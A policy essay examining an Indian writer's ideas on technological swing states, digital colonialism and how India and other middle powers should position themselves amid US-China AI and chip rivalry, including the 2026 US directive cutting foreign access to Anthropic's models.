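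Trump and Xi Jinping, meanwhile, reached an agreement in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. India's World sees it as a sign of rapprochement, which it argues could hurt India as much as rivalry does. Rivalry restricts everyone's access to chips and minerals. But if the two powers reconcile, the United States has less reason to court China's neighbours, and swing states lose their influence. CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, describes a grand bargain between the two powers as New Delhi's worst nightmare.

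In September 2026 the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

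These talks are weaker evidence against a tech cold war than they look. Washington and Moscow also talked, setting up a hotline in 1963 and negotiating over nuclear weapons for decades, and their blocs survived. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes the US and China now looking for common ground on risks while competing for AI partners, increasingly in Southeast Asia, one of the regions Suri had named. The American decision to license advanced chips for China is still stronger evidence against the Cold War comparison.

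### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced model Mythos 5, which it had restricted to a small group of users because of cybersecurity fears. The Trump administration then directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using the models, and the company took both offline to comply, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*.

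The directive distinguished only between Americans and everyone else, so a British or Japanese user, whose country had been in the top tier of the diffusion rule, was in the same position as a Chinese one. In March, Bhandari had advised Washington to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had already adopted. India had joined Pax Silica four months before the directive, and Abhay Karandikar, a member of the Indian government's policy think tank, said the episode showed that India had to become self-reliant. Soumitra Dutta, writing for Bruegel, urged Europe and its allies to plan for the same risk.

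The curbs did not last long. In July Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, defended them as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). That may well be true, and fear of a model's hacking abilities is a reason to limit access that has nothing to do with blocs. Still, partners learned that their membership did not exempt them. Buying from several suppliers was only a partial answer for companies that had built products on American models. The Pioneer's *The fable lesson* cites Saket Dandotia, an Indian founder whose business was affected, as saying that diversification gives companies time but not independence.

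### One contest or two?

The main alternative to the two-bloc picture is that chips and AI are separate contests. In *Chips, Code, and Control*, Abhivardhan and Panda (2026) argue that the chip sector is dividing because governments can police chips at ports and factories and a few suppliers control the chokepoints. AI also depends on data, talent, cloud services and open models, which cross borders much more easily, so it remains connected even as the chip war gets worse. A country could join an American chip coalition and quietly use Chinese cloud services for its businesses. On this view, middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have room to deal with both sides.

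Abhivardhan and Panda are right that joining one side's chip coalition need not settle whose software a country uses. But they name no country that has joined one side's coalition while using the other's software, and they draw the line in the wrong place. The division between models a country can download and models it can only rent matters more than the one between hardware and software. Foreigners lost access to Anthropic's models faster than any chip embargo could have worked, because a closed model runs on machines its owner controls. Abhivardhan and Panda themselves warn that a foreign platform can cut off access without a physical embargo. Even a downloaded model needs chips to run on, so the contests over chips and software are not fully separate.

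Suri's account is consistent with part of this. In his March 2025 column, he argued that closed AI would deepen India's dependence on foreign systems. According to Carnegie India's summary of his November 2024 article, he expected Trump to restrict access to AI innovation. His book also warns about shifting alignments, which is compatible with India joining Pax Silica and continuing to hedge.

The events of June 2026 are harder to reconcile with the swing-state argument, which depends on both powers wanting to sell to India. If both are competing for India, it can use each one's offers to get better terms from the other. The June directive covered only Anthropic's two models, so Indian companies could still turn to other American suppliers. But while the directive lasted, India had no better access to those two models than China did, despite its value as a swing state.

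## What does Suri think middle powers should do?

Suri's advice is based on a fear of digital colonialism, the lasting dependence of technology-poor countries on the firms, systems and rules of technology-rich ones. He wants middle powers, which have significant economic or technical strength but cannot match the United States or China across all of AI, to bargain well abroad and build their abilities at home. Nearly everything he has written on the subject is about India, and his domestic advice is much more detailed than his advice on bargaining.

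### How dependence builds up

In *Destiny in a microchip*, a Deccan Herald article from around the time of his book, Suri criticised Indians for congratulating themselves on their huge number of smartphone users. India was once the "jewel in the crown" of the British empire, he wrote, and now takes pride in holding the same place in the tech empires. He thinks it matters more who owns the infrastructure, code and data, and who can cut others off.

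A foreign shopping platform, for example, takes a cut of each sale and records what people search for and buy. Its owner uses those records to improve the service, which attracts more users and produces more records. A local competitor that starts without users or records struggles to catch up. Suri compares this to colonists claiming land by declaring it unoccupied. The profits go abroad, as the European trading companies' profits did.

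Technical standards create dependence more slowly. A company whose patented method becomes part of an international standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows it, which is one reason to want a say in writing the standard. Relying on foreign AI models is another risk. A bank that builds its customer service on a rented foreign model has to accept the owner's prices and redo the work if it loses access. Foreign users of Anthropic's newest models briefly lost access in June 2026.

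"Colonialism" is a strong word here. The East India Company had an army, and no colony could have expelled a foreign company as easily as India banned TikTok. Suri partly agrees. He says digital colonialism is not inevitable and governments like India's have many ways to resist it. He also hoped that blockchain, rivalry between the big technology firms and political movements against inequality would help, though blockchain has so far made little difference.

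India Stack, a set of public digital systems for identity, payments and sharing records, was a more promising option. Suri suggested that India export it, much as China exports cables and networks. Panellists at a discussion of his book preferred that India develop particular applications that could have their own markets abroad, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Book Talk* (2022).

India's public payments system, UPI, shows both the value and the limits of such infrastructure. India controls the system, and many banks and apps connect to it, so no single company can shut Indians out of digital payments. But in 2025 two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handled more than 80 per cent of UPI transactions.

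### What India can bargain with

Suri writes in his book that big digital markets and scarce raw materials make a country worth courting. Skilled workers are an obvious addition. A country has leverage because it can withhold these things, but Suri does not appear to have set out how a government should use any of them in a negotiation.

A market gives a government leverage because it can close the market to foreign companies, or demand local data centres and jobs in return for entry. AI companies want Indian users. In late 2025 OpenAI offered them a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan, and Google gave customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan. But an Indian startup can hardly charge for what Google gives away. And the more people rely on a foreign service, the harder it is for the government to threaten to block it, so the leverage is greatest before the country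 becomes dependent.

Talent gives a country less leverage, because engineers decide for themselves where to work. In September 2025 the United States put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas, which had mostly gone to Indians. Washington could restrict access to American jobs, and India had nothing to withhold in response.

In his April 2025 interview with StratNews Global, Suri named chip design and rare-earth processing as opportunities for India. About a fifth of the world's chip designers are Indian, but most of them work for foreign companies, which own the results. He described this problem in the Deccan Herald, writing that India must become "a tech nation, not just a talent nation" and stop relying on cheap engineering labour. In rare earths, India has some of the world's largest reserves but mines less than 1 per cent of global output. Its deposits contain little dysprosium or terbium,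 the elements that make China's export licences effective. Processing more of its own ore would protect India from some shortages but would not give it a chokepoint.

### Working with Washington

Suri wants India to work closely with the United States while guarding its strategic autonomy. The main channel for technology cooperation was the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technologies, or iCET, which the two countries' national security advisers launched in January 2023. Some critics called it symbolic, but Suri told StratNews Global that it had made "substantial progress" under Biden, including on joint development and engines for defence. By then Donald Trump and Narendra Modi had replaced it with an initiative called TRUST, which Suri called a rebranding in his March 2025 column.

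The engines are a mixed example. General Electric and the state-owned company Hindustan Aeronautics agreed in June 2023 to make F414 fighter engines in India, but they had not signed a final contract when Suri gave the interview. Late deliveries of another General Electric engine were also delaying India's own Tejas fighter. Suri did say, fairly, that the partnership needed to produce "specific, programmatic outcomes". But while India would learn a great deal from making American engines, doing so would also tie its air force to an American supplier for decades. Suri has not said how much of this dependence is compatible with strategic autonomy, which is the hardest question for anyone who wants both the partnership and autonomy.

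Jha (2026), in *A buyer's market for neutrality*, is more doubtful about autonomy itself. He argues that the US–China rivalry and middle powers' own technological dependence limit how far they can shape global rules. IANS (2026) reported in *India's AI Strategy* that Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, would replace the goal of autonomy with "strategic agency", the ability to influence standards and make choices that others have to take seriously. Suri's domestic programme is an attempt to give India that ability.

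### Why buying chips is not enough

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about $1.3 billion. It covers computing power, data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. In his February 2025 paper for Carnegie India, Suri argued that the government had in practice concentrated on computing power and, to some extent, on models for Indian languages. It had obtained 10,000 AI chips and planned to have more than 18,000, most of them Nvidia H100s.

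Suri thought the government was right to start with chips, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China might invade. But without training data and researchers who know what to train, a country with chips will mostly run other people's models.

His paper divides AI workers into three tiers: researchers at the top, application developers in the middle, and project managers and implementers at the bottom. India has plenty of people in the lower tiers, and its developers form the second-largest community on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its top researchers tend to leave. Nearly all of them went abroad in 2019, but by 2022 almost 20 per cent stayed, which Suri takes as evidence that India can keep them. The United States and China together have nearly 70 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, according to *Digital swing states*, an unsigned Telecomlive article.

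Suri proposes that 25 to 30 universities train top researchers and that four to six well-funded centres offer them internationally competitive pay. He also wants 25 to 30 technology companies to follow Microsoft, which had promised to teach AI skills to 10 million people. This training would help with the lower tiers of talent, where India is already strong, but the centres matter more.

The paper complains that foreign platforms hold most of the data on what Indians do online. Sarvam, one of India's better-funded AI startups, had to train its models partly on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. India's own records, such as those of its ports and toll booths, sit in separate government systems. The government planned a single platform to share datasets, but Suri expected it to be incomplete and badly organised. He would add private data marketplaces, appoint a chief data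 officer and digitise old regional newspapers and broadcasts. Digitising these archives is an especially good idea because it would supply text and speech in languages that are scarce online.

He would also use the voice and text traffic on India's phone networks, with privacy rules and consent, though it is hard to see how hundreds of millions of callers could meaningfully consent. Callers give up as much privacy to an Indian company as to Google, so it isn't clear why only the foreign company's use of the data should count as colonialism. Cheaper data would also help the sort of startup that Suri's fund invests in, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

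India's widest gap is in research. It spends about 0.6 per cent of GDP on research and development, against 3 to 4 per cent in countries known for innovation. Indian industry funds 36.4 per cent of this spending, compared with about 70 per cent in the United States. India ranked fourth for AI publications in 2010–19 but only fifteenth for citations, and eighth for AI patents in 2002–19. Only 16 per cent of its AI papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten countries that published most.

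The IndiaAI Mission set aside about $515 million for infrastructure, and the country's first three AI centres of excellence were to share about $110 million. By Suri's calculation, each centre would get roughly $7 million a year. DeepSeek and its parent company are thought to have spent $1.63 billion on servers, more than 200 times one centre's annual funding.

Suri wants the government to push India's large IT companies and conglomerates to do more research, and to let academics start companies based on their own work. He also suggests encouraging AI researchers at the roughly 1,700 offices that multinationals run in India, which employ 1.9 million people, to leave and found startups.

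### Can India raise its research spending?

Indian governments have promised for decades to spend more on research and have not done it. Suri makes much the same criticism, and his answer is that private companies must provide more of the money. The cabinet moved in that direction in July 2025, when it approved a fund of 1 trillion rupees, about $12 billion, to finance private research on easy terms.

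That is still small compared with the gap. India's economy is worth about $4 trillion, so raising research spending from 0.6 to 3 per cent of GDP would take nearly $100 billion more every year. No plausible budget will cover that soon. Suri's paper also proposes the cheaper plan of choosing a few fields where India has an advantage or a particular need, such as drug design, vaccine discovery and crop management. India could do this with the money it is likely to have. The broader goal of leading in cutting-edge AI research generally looks out of reach for now.

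### The case for open-source AI

The summary published with Suri's March 2025 column urged India to back open-source AI so that its startups could compete without depending on closed foreign systems. His Carnegie paper suggests India could do this by forming a coalition with Europe, the Middle East and others around open-source standards, and working with them on shared data and cloud computing. He hopes this would help prevent a "Second Great Divergence" between countries that have AI and countries that don't. The name recalls the nineteenth century, when industrial Europe pulled far ahead of Asia.

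The plan conflates open-weight and open-source models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters but keeps the training data, code and methods private, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A fully open-source model comes with what others need to inspect and rebuild it. Suri's paper calls DeepSeek's R1 open-source, although DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

The difference matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and using them also creates dependence. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that an Indian company has downloaded, but the model will be well behind within a year, and the company then has to hope DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a successor. The company also can't fully check what the developer trained the model to say or avoid. Suri does not appear to have answered this objection directly. His best available reply is that Indian researchers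 with good Indian data could adapt such models and eventually replace them.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued in an episode of *AI Futures*, the series Suri hosted for India's AI summit, that competing with the United States and China would take alliances of countries that share the cost of the most advanced models. This proposal demands more than Suri's coalition on standards, but it deals with the real obstacle, which is paying to train replacement models. Common standards only make open models easier to use once they exist.

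### Suri on the Delhi summit

The February 2026 summit was the first in its series to take place in the Global South. According to Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), it drew delegations from more than 80 countries and about 300,000 participants. The day after it closed, Suri praised it in The Week's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) as a "living strategy document" that let farmers, clerks and young lawyers test AI companies' ideas against their own needs. For example, he suggested that a health worker might use AI to screen villagers for cataracts without a stable internet connection, and that courts might use it to translate and summarise documents rather than aim for AI judges.

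The article is hard to reconcile with Suri's paper of a year earlier. He listed talent and data among the three things India lacked in the paper, but wrote in the article that India had both. He may have meant that a billion users produce plenty of data, even if researchers can't access it, but he didn't say so. He reported no progress on research funding. In April 2026, ThePrint, covering Stanford's AI Index, reported that India led the world in AI skills but that its talent was still leaving.

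His ambitions for India had changed too. The paper said that India could become a leader in cutting-edge research, while the article said that it should aim for the most human-centred AI ecosystem that could still compete, rather than try to be an "AI superpower". The article's goal is probably more realistic. But Suri had just hosted the summit's official podcast with the ministry that organised the event, and the magazine's note about him didn't mention this.

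Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, was much less impressed. He saw the summit as the end point of a move away from safety and regulation that began at the Paris summit a year before. Suri's article gives this reading some support because it treats the existential risks of AI as a San Francisco concern, far from the needs of a district hospital in Bihar. Only days earlier, Suri's own podcast had carried Bengio's warning that the risk of losing control of AI was no longer speculative.

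### Other strategies for middle powers

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends four routes to "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. Two of the routes are specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. A country that specialises puts its resources into becoming indispensable in one area, such as advanced hardware components, and uses that position as leverage.

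Suri admires this approach in Taiwan and the Netherlands, but in his Carnegie paper he asks India to improve almost everything at once. To choose a specialism, he would have to say what India should give up. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) comes closer to making that choice. He wants India to ask what the world needs from it, instead of what applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure. By that test, the cataract screening and court translation that Suri praised are worth having but give India no leverage.

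Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest goal than Suri's aim of leadership. It argues that middle powers need only enough capacity to keep a real choice between the United States and China, and should not try to do everything themselves or cut off useful partners. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reaches a similar view from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes the options as different forms of "managed dependency". Keeping a real choice is a better goal than leadership because a government can test whether it has one. It can ask how long its hospitals and banks would take to switch if an American or Chinese supplier cut them off, and spend money where switching would take longest.

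Middle powers would lose leverage if Washington and Beijing made a deal, and all these strategies have to allow for that. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that the superpowers disagree internally about what winning the AI race would mean, so a middle power can't be sure which of its assets they will value. Suri has no direct answer to this beyond his book's warning that alignments shift. But his domestic advice does not depend on the rivalry, because Indian researchers and datasets would be just as useful after a deal, while an offer to tilt towards one side might be worth very little. If India has to choose, it should prioritise its researchers and datasets.

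### Beyond India

Few middle powers have India's market, so most cannot bargain as it does. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) lists technological capacity as one of the things that make a country a "technological swing state", so many of the places where Suri sees the two powers competing don't qualify. One of Suri's *AI Futures* episodes included the question of why a single Chinese university has more computing power than the whole of Africa. A country that short of computing power has little to withhold from either side, and chips may well be its most urgent need.

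Some of the advice would also work for other countries. Almost any country can digitise its archives, open up government data and pay its best researchers more. Open models are even more valuable to a small country than to India, because a small country has less hope of training its own.

But one of his remedies would help India at the expense of other countries. His Carnegie paper proposes visas to attract scientists from South Asia, Africa and elsewhere, and says India would benefit from the brain drain in those regions. Nepal or Kenya would suffer the same loss that India complains of when its researchers move to California.

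India is also becoming a supplier of technology. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that countries in the Global South have more choice of AI partners as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. The terms on which India supplies its technology will largely determine whether it creates a new dependence. The Philippines and Ethiopia, for instance, have built national identity systems on MOSIP, a platform developed in Bangalore. Its code is open source, so they can run and change it without India's permission.
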